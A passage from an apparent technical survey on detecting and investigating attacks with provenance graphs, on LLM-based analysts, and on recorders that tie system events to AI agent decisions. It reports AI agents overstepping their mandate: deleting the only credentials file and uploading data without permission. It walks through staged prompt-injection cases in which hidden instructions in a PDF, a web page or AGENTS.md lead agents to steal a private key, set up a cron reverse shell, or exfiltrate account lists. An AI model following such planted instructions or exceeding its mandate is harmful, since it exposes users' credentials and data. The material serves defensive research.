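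False alarms from agents may be easier to group than those from people. If thousands of agents run the same model with the same tools, one software update could cause thousands of nearly identical alarms, and an analyst could dismiss them together. But if many agents read the same malicious document and follow its instructions, their harmful actions will also be common across the company, and NoDoze would score them as less suspicious with each repetition.

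### Separate profiles, containers and narrower rules

Instead of comparing every agent with every other process, a detector could learn one profile for agents that fix software bugs and another for agents that search the web. The similarity between repeated runs in *AgentSpy* supports this approach, but those runs repeated identical, known tasks. A user's next request may combine several tasks or fit none of the profiles. Each profile would also have less training data, and a new model version might change how agents carry out every task. The drop in AUC between machines suggests that such changes could make detection less accurate, though nobody has measured this for agents.

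Isolating each run is a stronger response to this problem. *AgentCgroup* ran each coding task in its own container, a restricted environment with its own files and processes, and *AgentSpy* uses a small virtual machine for each run. This separates the agent's activity from the user's and keeps each graph small. It also gives every task a known starting point, so a detector can distinguish files supplied with the task from those the agent created. But a container used for only one task has little history for a detector to learn from. Isolation also doesn't change the base rate, so a detector may still have to find three attacks among 300,000 graphs.

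A container's main advantage may be that it limits what an agent can do. If the container in the config.pdf example doesn't include id_rsa, the script can't steal it, even if no detector flags the attempt. But many useful tasks require some credentials or network access, and the detection problem remains for attacks that stay within those permissions.

Narrow rules about outcomes, such as access to a private key, avoid much of the variability because the file is the same however the agent reaches it. Elastic, a security vendor, advises companies to filter out noisy activity, such as repeated software installations, based on which process started it and what the machine is for. It recommends keeping alerts for access to credentials and connections to unusual destinations, even when the agent is approved. Elastic gives no false alarm rates for this approach. Bühler and colleagues' rules flagged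 four of the five kinds of attack tested, but the rules can only detect outcomes that someone has thought to forbid.

Such a rule can also use bait. *AgentSpy* describes a related system, SkillDetonate, which replaces the contents of sensitive files with placeholders and raises an alarm if data derived from a placeholder reach an untrusted host. A company could similarly put a fake id_rsa in each container. No legitimate task would need to send it anywhere, so an alarm would probably be correct even if harmful runs were very rare. The bait would not protect the real credentials that a task needs.

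## Language models as analysts of provenance graphs

Even after a correct alarm, an analyst still has to work out what happened. Since 2025, researchers have handed more of this work to language models, which can explain what many commands are for and how attackers tend to use them. In tests on recorded attacks, the best of these systems recovered most of each attack in a graph small enough to read. These scores rest on narrow evidence, however, because nearly all the tests use DARPA's recordings, whose attacks DARPA has described in public documents. A model can also write a convincing account of an attack around harmless events.

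Threat hunting means searching a network's records for intruders that no alarm has identified. A hunter forms a hypothesis, such as "someone has copied a private key", looks for events that would support it, and revises it based on the results. The systems described here use parts of this cycle, but they all start from an alert or a detector's output, so they automate the investigation after an alarm more than the hunt itself.

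### Why the model sees only part of the graph

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. One recording used to test Minos, a system for backward tracing, has 18.5 million edges, of which 15 belong to the attack. If each edge takes 20 tokens (word fragments) to describe, the whole graph would take 370 million tokens, far too many for even a million-token context. Wang and colleagues, who built Minos, also tested a single GPT-5.2 agent that could query the graph freely. On the two recordings from TRACE, the agent filled its context and stopped early, after finding less than a quarter of each attack.

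In the usual design, therefore, a detector or a database query selects a small part of the graph, and the model judges the events in it using added information, such as threat reports or records of normal activity. The software saves the findings between steps, because a model keeps nothing from one request to the next. At the end, a model writes up the findings as a report.

### Tracing backward by hypothesis

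BackTracker follows every event that could have influenced the one under investigation. Minos, published in July 2026, has a language model decide what to look for next. It divides the work among four roles:

1. The planner forms a hypothesis about what the attacker did earlier and asks for matching events. If data have left the machine, for example, it may ask which process read a password file.
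2. The query agent turns the request into a database query. It counts the matches first, and if there are more than 50 it asks the planner for a narrower request.
3. The assessment group judges each event. One model argues that the event is malicious, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides.
4. The memory agent adds confirmed events to a running summary and to a list of the attack stages found so far.

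The loop ends when the stages lead back to the initial break-in, when 20 rounds in a row add nothing, or after 75 rounds.

In the config.pdf example, the planner might start from e8 and query what dump-proc had read. A shell can load many files when it starts, and if there were more than 50, the planner might request only those in the folder that holds the user's keys. It would then find id_rsa but miss sqldump.sh, and so lose the path back to the document. Wang and colleagues consider such omissions unlikely because the planner uses the information it already has to narrow its requests. Their results give some support to this view, since recall fell from 92% to 85% when they removed the counting step.

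The debate in the third step is meant to counter the tendency of language models to go along with whatever a request implies. Without the debate, the share of reported edges that belonged to the attack fell from 64% to 51%. Both sides must give a source for each claim, and a program flags any cited threat report that the system did not retrieve. This catches invented references, but not real ones that fail to support the claim.

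The table gives averages over 14 attack scenarios, 11 from DARPA's recordings and three from the Aurora dataset. DepImpact is an older method that scores how much each event contributed to the alert. The real attacks had 24 edges on average.

| System | Attack edges found | Reported edges that belonged to the attack | Edges reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 72% | 14% | 129 |
| DepImpact | 66% | 24% | 68 |
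| Single GPT-5.2 agent | 40% | 15% | 120 |
| Minos | 92% | 64% | 35 |

Minos therefore found about 22 of the 24 edges and added about 13 that did not belong. An analyst can check 35 edges by hand, so this is an improvement. Much of the improvement depends on the list of stages, which determines when the planner stops. Without the list, Minos reported 98 edges, and only 28% of them belonged to the attack. The list can also end the search too soon. In one CADETS scenario, a single technique fitted several stages, and Minos stopped after finding six of the eight edges.

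The choice of model matters too. Minos uses GPT-5.2-Codex to write queries and GPT-5.2 for everything else. When a much smaller model wrote the queries, recall fell to 45% because many of the queries did not run. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen-Max in the other roles made almost no difference.

The test gave Minos a favourable starting point because each trace began from the last malicious event in the attack. The alert was therefore always correct, and the rest of the attack had already happened. In practice, most alerts are false, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether Minos would dismiss a false alert or reconstruct an attack that never happened. Minos also took about 21 minutes per trace on average, compared with seconds for NoDoze and DepImpact, so it is better suited to explaining an attack than to stopping one.

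### Knowing what is normal on the machine

Minos draws on general knowledge of attacks, which can mislead a model that does not know what the machine normally does. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) describes an early system that turns a detector's output into a written report. The system converts suspicious parts of the graph into timestamped sentences and asks a model to list the indicators of compromise, which are names and addresses that point to an attack. It removes any indicator that does not appear in the log before the model writes the report.

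*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that OCR-APT's published reports on a FreeBSD machine described some routine activity as part of an attack. The reports presented vmstat, a program that displays memory use, as reconnaissance, and a scheduled backup of package data as an attempt to gain higher privileges and keep access to the machine.

Zheng and colleagues' own system, ANCHOR, gives the model a record of normal activity on the machine. Like Kairos, its detector predicts the type of each event in 15-minute windows and treats a large error as suspicious. But it sets a separate threshold for each type of event r in each window W:

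τ(W, r) = μ(W, r) + k · σ(W, r),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors for that type, and k is a constant chosen on harmless data. On the same FreeBSD machine, the median error in normal use was about 0.08 for reading a file and 6.48 for receiving data from a network. A single threshold would flag many harmless network events and overlook unusual reads.

ANCHOR then groups windows into one investigation if they share an entity in the same rare role, even if the windows are a day apart. A role is what the entity does, such as starting other programs. If an entity appeared in a role in n of N harmless windows, its rarity in that role is log(N/n). With 500 harmless windows, a role seen in 250 of them scores 0.7 and one seen only once scores 6.2.

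The model examines the linked windows in order.

1. ANCHOR takes one process and everything directly connected to it. It retrieves records of how that process normally behaves, a list of risky file accesses, and any findings from earlier windows.
2. The model labels this fragment as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious.
3. If the label is "suspicious", ANCHOR looks up every object in the fragment. If the normal record lacks any of them, the fragment becomes highly suspicious automatically. Otherwise, the model judges it again with the extra records.
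4. Only highly suspicious fragments enter the case file, which the model uses to interpret later windows and to write its report.

The last rule keeps doubtful findings from influencing later ones, but it could also remove the start of an attack. In the config.pdf example, the fragment around dump-proc contains the script, the private key and the outside address, so ANCHOR would probably keep it. The fragment around code-proc shows only a coding agent reading a document and editing a script. If the model labelled that fragment likely benign, the report would describe the theft without tracing it back to the document.

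Across six DARPA recordings, ANCHOR's reports included 54 of 84 known indicators (64%) but assigned only 31 of the 84 (37%) to a correct stage of the attack. An analyst would therefore often get the right file or address with a wrong explanation of its purpose. ANCHOR did worst on the two Android recordings, where it found 10 of 32 indicators. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the sparse record of normal activity on Android.

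The records of normal activity seem to be worth the effort. On the FreeBSD machine, the model found 7 of 16 indicators from the selected evidence alone and 14 with all the added context. Records of how processes normally interact gave the largest single gain. The choice of detector also matters. On one Linux recording, the same model found none of the seven indicators when Zheng and colleagues gave it suspicious nodes from FLASH, but all seven when it had ANCHOR's own evidence.

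### Letting the model look further

OCR-APT mostly summarises what its detector has found. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more freedom to search. Its detector learns how each named program usually behaves and raises an alert if, for instance, a web server starts acting like a file-search tool. An analyst agent compares each alert with normal examples. An investigator agent looks at neighbouring entities for new leads, which the analyst must confirm. A leader agent tries to fit the findings into one attack and sends the others to look for missing steps, and a reporter agent writes the result.

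In five attacks from two DARPA recordings, the detector's alerts covered 14 of 49 indicators. After ProvAgent's investigation, coverage rose to 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 with GPT-5.2. The agents started from very noisy alerts, since only 71 of the 6,645 nodes the detector flagged on the THEIA recording were malicious.

Yan and colleagues also reran OCR-APT and reported much lower scores than its developers had. The table shows how widely its results vary on two Engagement 3 recordings.

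| Tested by | Model | Indicators found, CADETS | Indicators found, THEIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aly and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 11 of 16 | 5 of 7 |
| Aly and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B) | 10 of 16 | 5 of 7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 of 16 | 5 of 7 |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 17 |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 17 |

The last two rows cover one attack per recording and use a different list of indicators, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Even so, OCR-APT scored highest when its developers tested it and lower when its competitors did. The scores for Minos, ANCHOR and ProvAgent also come from their developers, and could likewise drop if others repeat the tests.

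The next table compares what each system recovered and what it cost to run. The second column can't be used to rank the systems, because they were tested on different attacks and their results were counted in different ways.

| System and model | Share of the attacks recovered | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minos, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex | 92% of edges | 164,000 tokens per trace |
| ANCHOR, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54 of 84 indicators | $0.67 to $1.31 per day of logs |
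| OCR-APT, GPT-4o-mini | 42 of 57 indicators | Under $0.01 per day of logs, measured with DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| ProvAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 of 49 indicators | $0.40 per day of logs on THEIA |
| ProvAgent, GPT-5.2 | 40 of 49 indicators | $3.13 per day of logs on THEIA |

These amounts are small for a single investigation but add up if a company runs one on every machine every day. At ANCHOR's rates, a year would cost between $245 and $478 per machine, compared with about $4.50 for storing the partly reduced logs of the bank described earlier. Quiet days would presumably cost less because the detector would pass fewer windows to the model.

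### Steps that the log does not support

A model can add false details to its account of an attack in several ways, some easier to catch than others. The simplest is inventing a name. When Aly and colleagues asked a model to write a whole report from a single prompt, it mentioned programs that were not in the graph, such as malicious.exe and vulnerable_service.exe. OCR-APT's check removes such names because a program can search the log for them.

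The check can't catch a false interpretation of a real event. The program vmstat did run on the FreeBSD machine, so its name passes, but calling it reconnaissance is wrong. The check also can't catch a model connecting two real events that no path connects. In the config.pdf example, a report might state that web-proc read the private key, and it would pass because both names are in the log, even though the log records no such read.

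Minos is less exposed to this problem because its graph consists of events returned by the database. Its mistakes are mostly harmless events that it wrongly includes, and an analyst can look each one up. Written reports could be checked in a similar way if every sentence had to cite the events behind it. A program could then confirm that those events exist and that a path connects them in the right order. Deciding whether an event was malicious would still require judgement.

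That judgement seems to depend heavily on examples of normal activity. When Yan and colleagues removed both of the analyst's sources of such examples, the investigation never finished. The analyst kept confirming harmless irregularities as attacks, and each one produced new leads to investigate.

The main scores for OCR-APT, ANCHOR and ProvAgent measure how much of the real attack a report includes, so they reveal little about such additions. A report that listed every program on the machine as malicious would get a perfect score for indicators. ANCHOR's results on the Engagement 5 CADETS recording show that some errors reach the final account. That account included evidence from 14 windows, but only 12 windows are labelled as containing the attack, so at least two of the 14 were harmless according to the labels.

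### Whether the models already knew the attacks

DARPA released a written account of the Engagement 3 attacks with the data in 2018, and many papers have discussed the attacks since. A model trained on these texts might recognise an attacker's address from memory instead of inferring its role from the events. Its score would then overstate how well it could investigate a new attack.

Aly and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the datasets, but argue that memorization does not explain OCR-APT's results because Llama 3, with only 8 billion parameters, did nearly as well as GPT-4o-mini. This is weak evidence, since a small model can still memorize a few distinctive file names.

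The failure of the single GPT-5.2 agent is better evidence that the model can't simply recite the attacks. The agent used the same model as most of Minos and had the same search tools, but it found only 40% of the attack edges. ANCHOR's model also labelled the fragment with one of the attackers' known addresses only "suspicious" at first. These results don't rule out that memory helps once a system has shown the model the right events.

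Another possible source of leakage in Minos is the collection of threat reports from which it retrieves passages. Without these passages, recall fell from 92% to 72%. The reports may have helped by describing attack techniques in general, but if any of them described the test attacks, the model could have looked up the answer.

A direct test would replace the names and addresses in a recording with equally plausible ones and change the dates, leaving the graph otherwise unchanged. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model had relied on memory. Testing on recordings made after the model's training ended would be better still.

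### Performance on other machines

The only results here from outside DARPA's programmes are for Minos on three scenarios from Aurora, in which software generated the attacks. Minos did slightly better on them than on DARPA's recordings. It found 96% of the attack edges, and 73% of the edges it reported were correct. This is mild evidence that Minos was not relying on memorised answers, but NoDoze and DepImpact also found more of these attacks, so they were probably easier. The attacks followed ATT&CK's order of stages closely, which suits Minos's stopping rule. Researchers from the group behind Minos had also helped to create the dataset.

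None of these tests took place on a working company network, where Xiao and colleagues found that learned detectors did much worse. A language model might handle unfamiliar software better because its training covers what many programs do. That training would not cover a company's own scripts, though, and a record of normal activity would need updating as those scripts changed.

AI agents would make such a record harder to maintain. ANCHOR upgrades any suspicious fragment that contains an object missing from the record, so a single doubtful judgement about an agent's new script could put harmless work in the case file. Analysts can add false alarms to the record, but this would help little with scripts that agents use only once.

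An attacker may also use text in a log, such as a file name or a command, to influence the model that reads it. Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the model, so they propose no isolation against this.

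## Linking system events to an AI agent's decisions

The fifth premise was that investigators can tie a harmful chain to an agent's decision. In the config.pdf example, the system events stop at code-proc and don't include the model's reply that called for its edit. Recorders published in 2025 and 2026 can often supply this link, sometimes even for events after the agent has exited, but their developers have tested them on only a few staged cases. None has measured how often the links are wrong in ordinary use. A link to a reply also doesn't explain why the model gave it.

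Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what low-level events show and what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to tidy up code but reads a malicious instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor. The agent's software might report only that a script ran successfully, while the operating system's log shows a shell writing to a file. Neither record shows that the agent had stopped doing what the user asked. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends mapping low-level events to high-level ones and documenting who or what originally initiated each action.

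A recorder can connect the two records in three main ways. It can match them afterwards, mark processes and files while the agent is using them, or link them only when exactly one process fits.

### Matching by ancestry, time and arguments

Agents encrypt their traffic with the model provider, so a recorder that only monitors the network can't read it. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions that the agent's software calls to encrypt and decrypt data. It reads each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. The investigator gets the text without relying on the agent's software to report it, which removes one weakness of the agent trace.

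AgentSight also records system calls, and uses three signals to match them with replies:

- **Process ancestry:** the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event happened shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the matched record and looks for signs of an attack or a fault.

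In the config.pdf example, if the reply that called for the edit arrived 200 milliseconds before code-proc changed the script, all three signals would agree. The theft is harder to match to a reply. Ancestry links dump-proc to the executor agent, whose model had only output an instruction to run the script. The lines that read the key came from a reply to the code agent more than two minutes earlier. Argument matching might still find that reply, but only if the reply contained the name of the key file or the attacker's address in full.

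Timing is also weak evidence of which agent caused an event on a busy machine. If ten agents each receive a reply every five seconds on average, at random moments, the chance that at least one of the other nine received a reply in the half-second before a given event is about 59%. Investigators can use process ancestry to tell these agents apart if each has its own process, but Wong and Chen point out that a sub-agent may share a process with its parent.

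Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three programming tasks with the coding agent Claude Code. It slowed the tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. In the first of three case studies, the agent followed a project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The other two case studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six coding agents that delayed one another. Zheng and colleagues say the three signals "definitively establish" causal relationships, but they don't report how many links were correct.

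### A scheduled job that runs after the agent has exited

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for attacks whose harm comes later. In their main example, an attacker gets an agent to write a script, payload.sh, and add an entry to the crontab, the file that lists the jobs the Linux service cron runs and when it runs them. The agent then exits. An hour later, cron reads the crontab and starts a shell, which runs the script and opens a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the machine.

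AgentSight's signals work poorly here. Cron started the shell, so the shell is not a descendant of the agent, and AgentSight's filter discards its events before matching. The one-hour delay is also 7,200 times the half-second window. Extending the window to an hour would make every reply in that hour a candidate, which is 360 replies for an agent that receives one every ten seconds. The name payload.sh might still match, but another program could have replaced the file in the meantime.

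An ordinary provenance graph does better, because the two files connect the agent to the shell however much time has passed. But the trace ends at the agent's process, which may have received hundreds of replies.

AgentLoupe adds the missing detail by giving each new prompt a number and passing it on as a mark. If the prompt that led to the scheduled job had the number 17, the marks would spread as follows:

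1. AgentLoupe reads the prompt before encryption and marks the part of the agent's process that sent it with 17.
2. The process writes payload.sh and the crontab entry, and both files receive the mark.
3. An hour later, cron opens the crontab and picks up the mark.
4. The shell that cron starts inherits the mark, and would also pick it up by running payload.sh.
5. The shell opens the connection, and AgentLoupe records this event with the number 17.

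An investigator who starts from the connection can look up 17 and read the conversation. The delay makes no difference, because the mark stays with the files.

Bao and colleagues staged this attack and recovered the whole path from 165 log entries. In their second case study, the agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. A later session loaded the file and ran the planted command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, using 126 log entries. In both case studies, a language model that read the linked record reported the attack. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss these links, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

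They did compare the two systems' speed, on one machine with five runs of each task.

| Task | Extra time, AgentSight | Extra time, AgentLoupe without passing on marks | Extra time, AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

A recorder can't make a task faster, so the negative figure gives an idea of how much runs vary by chance. Even so, a slowdown of at most 8% would be acceptable on many machines.

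The main uncertainty is how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses related ones. This hasn't been measured, and two successful case studies aren't enough to establish it. Both errors could occur with the scheduled job. If cron kept mark 17 after reading the crontab, every other job it started could carry the mark too, and the nightly backup would appear to be the agent's work. AgentLoupe lets users make marks expire, but a mark that expired after 30 minutes would be gone before the hourly job ran. Measuring these errors would require recordings of busy machines where the true cause of each event is already known.

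### Agent-Warden's four rules

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, present a simpler system that doesn't read the agent's conversation. Its mark is either present or absent, and shows only that a process or file is associated with a monitored agent. Four rules determine how it spreads:

1. **From process to process:** a new process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a different program.
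2. **From process to file:** when a marked process successfully writes to a file, the file becomes marked. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.
3. **From file to process:** when an unmarked process successfully reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
4. **From child to parent on exit:** when a process ends, its parent takes on the mark.

The paper expresses these rules as a single update formula:

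τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ C⁽ᵗ⁾).

Here τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is a row of ones and zeros that shows which processes and files have the mark before event t. C⁽ᵗ⁾ is a table of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the influence's source and the column of the entity it reaches. The symbol ⊗ means matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ applies "or" at each position. The event therefore marks the entity that the influence reaches if the source has the mark, and all existing marks remain.

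Suppose cron, instead of exec-proc, had started the shell that ran the altered script. The entries in the row τ stand for code-proc, sqldump.sh and the shell, in that order. The row starts as (1, 0, 0) because only code-proc is marked. When code-proc writes the script, C has its 1 in row 1, column 2, so τ ⊗ C is (0, 1, 0) and τ becomes (1, 1, 0). When the shell reads the script, C has its 1 in row 2, column 3, and τ becomes (1, 1, 1).

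The formula never changes a 1 back to 0, so marks can accumulate. The fourth rule adds to this problem. Cui and colleagues included it to keep short-lived helper processes connected to the agent that used them. But if a user displays a marked file with the command `cat`, the `cat` process becomes marked when it reads the file and passes the mark to the user's shell when it exits. Everything the user then runs from that shell is also marked. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can create false links when the parent doesn't use what the child produced.

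The test of Agent-Warden used one prepared scenario, in which an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, the script had the file renamed, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's software reports about itself, lost track of the activity at the file. Agent-Warden recovered every expected link in all 30 runs in each of four settings, which combined two types of processor with two ways of storing the marks. In a separate speed test that repeatedly created processes and wrote and renamed files, Agent-Warden caused an average slowdown of between 0.2% and 3.5%.

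These runs are good evidence that the rules work as intended, but weak evidence of their accuracy. The researchers designed the scenario to produce a particular graph and checked that each expected link was present. They did not count false marks during a day of mixed work by agents and people. Even for this one scenario, a system that fails in 10% of runs would still succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time.

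Another weakness is that Agent-Warden keeps its file marks in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and may disappear earlier if the kernel runs short of memory. In one run, the link survived when a program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished. But intruders often use scheduled jobs because the jobs survive a restart. AgentLoupe also keeps its marks in kernel memory, so it presumably has the same problem. Storing marks on disk with the files, as Cui and colleagues suggest, would help. An investigator could also recover the link from a saved log of the original write, as long as the file keeps the same identifier after the restart.

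### Linking only when one process fits

Wong and Chen consider a false link more damaging than an admitted gap, because it can blame one agent for what another did. Their recorder, ExecWeave, takes each command in the agent trace and looks for the process that carried it out:

1. It searches from the time of the command until the tool reports a result, the next command appears, or three seconds pass, whichever comes first.
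2. It lists the processes that started in that period and whose program name or arguments are compatible with the command.
3. If exactly one process remains, it links the command to that process. Otherwise, it makes no link.

If K(s) is the set of compatible processes for command s, the rule is

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise.

ExecWeave labels each such link "inferred" and "non-causal" and keeps the events that support it. An investigator can then tell a guess from a direct observation, which is difficult when all the lines in a graph look the same.

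The rule works only if the true process is in the record. In controlled tests, ExecWeave correctly made no link when several processes fitted, whereas a version that chose the nearest one made false links. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to that process. A much simpler rule that compared only the program's location did equally well, so these tests don't show that the rest of the matching improves accuracy.

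In practice, ExecWeave's portable version can miss processes because it takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals. It caught a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs with snapshots every 20 milliseconds, but in none of 30 with snapshots every 500 milliseconds. At the longer interval, it caught even a process that lasted about 263 milliseconds in only 13 of 30 runs.

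Suppose two agents run similar short commands at almost the same time, and each process independently has a 60% chance of being recorded. The table shows what happens when ExecWeave looks for the first agent's process.

| Processes in the record | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | No link |
| Only the correct one | 24% | Correct link |
| Only the other one | 24% | False link |
| Neither | 16% | No link |

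Half of the links would be false at any detection rate below 100%, as long as the rate is the same for both processes. With a complete record, ExecWeave would correctly make no link in this situation.

Snapshots in ExecWeave's portable version also increased running time, by a median of 408.8% on the shortest of three workloads, 85.2% on the middle one and 62.3% on the longest. All three involve many files and short-lived processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down less. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead follow system calls directly, which avoids the gaps between snapshots, but Wong and Chen did not measure that version's slowdown under comparable conditions.

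ExecWeave was also run once with a real team of agents and a model on the same machine. All three references to processes in the agent trace led to the right process. This shows that the parts work together, but one run is not enough to estimate an error rate.

### Finding whole attacks with both records

MAScope, the system behind the config.pdf example, matches the two records using synchronised clocks and shared identifiers, such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses. It then checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether confidential data reach an unauthorised destination, and whether each agent stays within its role. In the example, the first two checks raised alarms, and the third did not run because no one had defined the agents' roles. Judging what a request permits is difficult, and Wei and colleagues report only this case study, so there is no evidence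 of how often MAScope would flag harmless work.

Cai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MAScope, ran a larger test of a similar system, AScope, using ten staged scenarios with about 2,000 log entries each. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes (76%) and flagged only two harmless ones. It recovered 13 of the 23 attack paths and reported three false ones. It missed some paths because it merges those that meet at the same node. Connecting the events greatly improved detection, as the same language model found only 21% of the malicious nodes when it read the raw logs without the graph.

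Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on 645 agent traces that had no system events. It identified 284 of the 288 successful attacks but raised false alarms on 81 of the other 357 traces. AlignmentCheck, which examines only the agent's trace, also found 284 attacks, with 35 false alarms. According to the researchers, AScope had trouble distinguishing an agent that had only seen a malicious instruction from one that had carried it out. System events should help because they show whether the harmful action took place, but this could not be tested on this dataset.

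These results measure how well AScope finds attacks, but not how often it links a system event to the right reply. Wang and colleagues surveyed provenance for AI agents and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain.

### What the recorders cover

Each recorder covers a limited set of operations. Agent-Warden, for example, doesn't yet mark network connections. Recorders that read the agent's conversation also have to recognise the encryption software and message format the agent uses, so they may need changes for a new agent program or model provider.

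Marks, like the rest of the local record, don't extend to another machine unless that machine also runs a recorder and the two share identifiers. Missing links are therefore weak evidence that no agent was involved.

Like other recorders that run on the machine they record, these systems rely on an uncompromised kernel. Wang and colleagues add that the systems they surveyed don't establish that anyone could detect later changes to an agent trace.

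### From the reply to the reason

Even with a correct link to a reply, an investigator can answer only some of their questions. The table shows what each kind of evidence would add in the config.pdf example.

| Question | Evidence needed | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which process changed the script? | System events | code-proc |
| Which reply called for the change? | A link between the two records | A reply to the code agent just before 10:02:40 |
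| What could have influenced the reply? | The full prompt | The document and everything else in the context |
| What did influence it? | Repeated runs with parts of the prompt removed | Possibly the document, if removing it stops the malicious edit |

AgentSight and AgentLoupe can provide the second answer and often the third, because they record prompts as well as replies. Agent-Warden provides only the first, and none of the three provides the fourth.

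Database researchers make a similar distinction. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains that where-provenance is the origin of a value, why-provenance is the source records needed to justify it, and how-provenance is the transformations that produced it. A link from the edited script to a reply is closest to where-provenance. It shows that the malicious lines came from the model, but not which of the 31 items in the context led the model to write them.

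*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software layer for running agents that records the steps from a model's reply to its effects. The paper states that the links between these steps describe structure and do not establish why the model acted. It contrasts them with AttriGuard, which replays the agent's decision under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted content.

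Investigators cannot always use the model's written reasoning to find out why it acted. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return this reasoning encrypted, which leaves the investigator with only the actions. Readable reasoning is still the model's own account, and it may be incomplete or wrong. For example, a model that followed a hidden instruction in config.pdf might write only that it was updating the script as requested.

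Comparing the text of the reply with the items in the context can provide evidence with less computation than repeated runs. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) do this in *AGENTTRAILS* because agent traces rarely record which earlier output a later tool call used. Their system looks for identifiers, file names and addresses that appear in both the output and the call, and keeps exact matches separate from weaker similarities. To test it, they have labelled 234 such dependencies by hand in ten traces, but they have not finished the evaluation.

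If the address 198.51.100.7 appeared in config.pdf and nowhere else in the context, its presence in the malicious lines would be strong evidence that the agent took it from the document. But the document could have listed the address as an ordinary setting, so the match would not prove that it contained an instruction to send the key there. The investigator would still have to read the document, and might have to repeat the request without it.

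## When the harmful actor is an authorised agent

The fourth premise was that an analyst or a detector can tell a harmful chain from harmless work. This is often possible with an intruder, because breaking in leaves traces that ordinary work does not. An authorised agent uses valid credentials and trusted programs, so it leaves no such traces. A provenance graph can still show what the agent did, but whether the chain was harmful often depends on facts outside the graph, such as what the user asked for or who owns the account that received the data. Several proposals from 2026 add a record of permissions to supply some of these facts. The evidence for these proposals so far comes from small sets of staged attacks.

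### Unusual, unauthorised, harmful and intended

An action is unusual if it differs from what normally happens on the machine, and unauthorised if nobody entitled to permit it has permitted it. It is harmful if it damages someone's interests, and the harm is intended if someone meant to cause it. These four properties tend to occur together in a break-in, so a detector can treat one as evidence of the others. In an agent's work, each can occur without the other three.

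| Example | Unusual | Unauthorised | Harmful | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs a new compiler for the first time, as the user asked | Yes | No | No | No |
| An agent that uploads files every day puts public data on a paste site without permission | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agent empties a folder every Friday, as instructed, and this week the folder held the only copy of a contract | No | No | Yes | No |
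| An employee who plans to sell a customer list has an agent open it, as his job allows, then changes his mind | No | No | No | Yes |

The paste-site example is adapted from a case that Bühler and colleagues describe. An agent had already found the right data, but uploaded them to a public site without permission because its browser tool required a web address to cite.

The operating system lets an agent do anything the user's account can do, but the user's request usually covers much less. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the term "effective mandate" for what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses a code repository and sends its report to an outside address. This is fine if the user asked for the report to go there, but not if the user wanted only a local summary,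 though the system events could be identical in both cases.

An agent can exceed its mandate and do serious harm without any attacker. In the main example in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes only the two junk files, but an overeager one also deletes .env.old, the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A provenance graph would record that deletion accurately, but an analyst who traced it back would find no intruder.

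### Why the usual signs disappear

Detectors built to find intruders look for signs such as an initial compromise, unknown code or a gain in privileges. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent on a shared research cluster can do harm without producing these signs. The agent reads a malicious instruction hidden in a data file and follows it with the user's own credentials. Login checks succeed because the credentials are valid. File permissions don't stop the agent either, and if the user belongs to three projects, an agent working on one can read the data of all three. The agent can then send the stolen data out inside encrypted requests to the model provider, which the network must allow for the agent to work.

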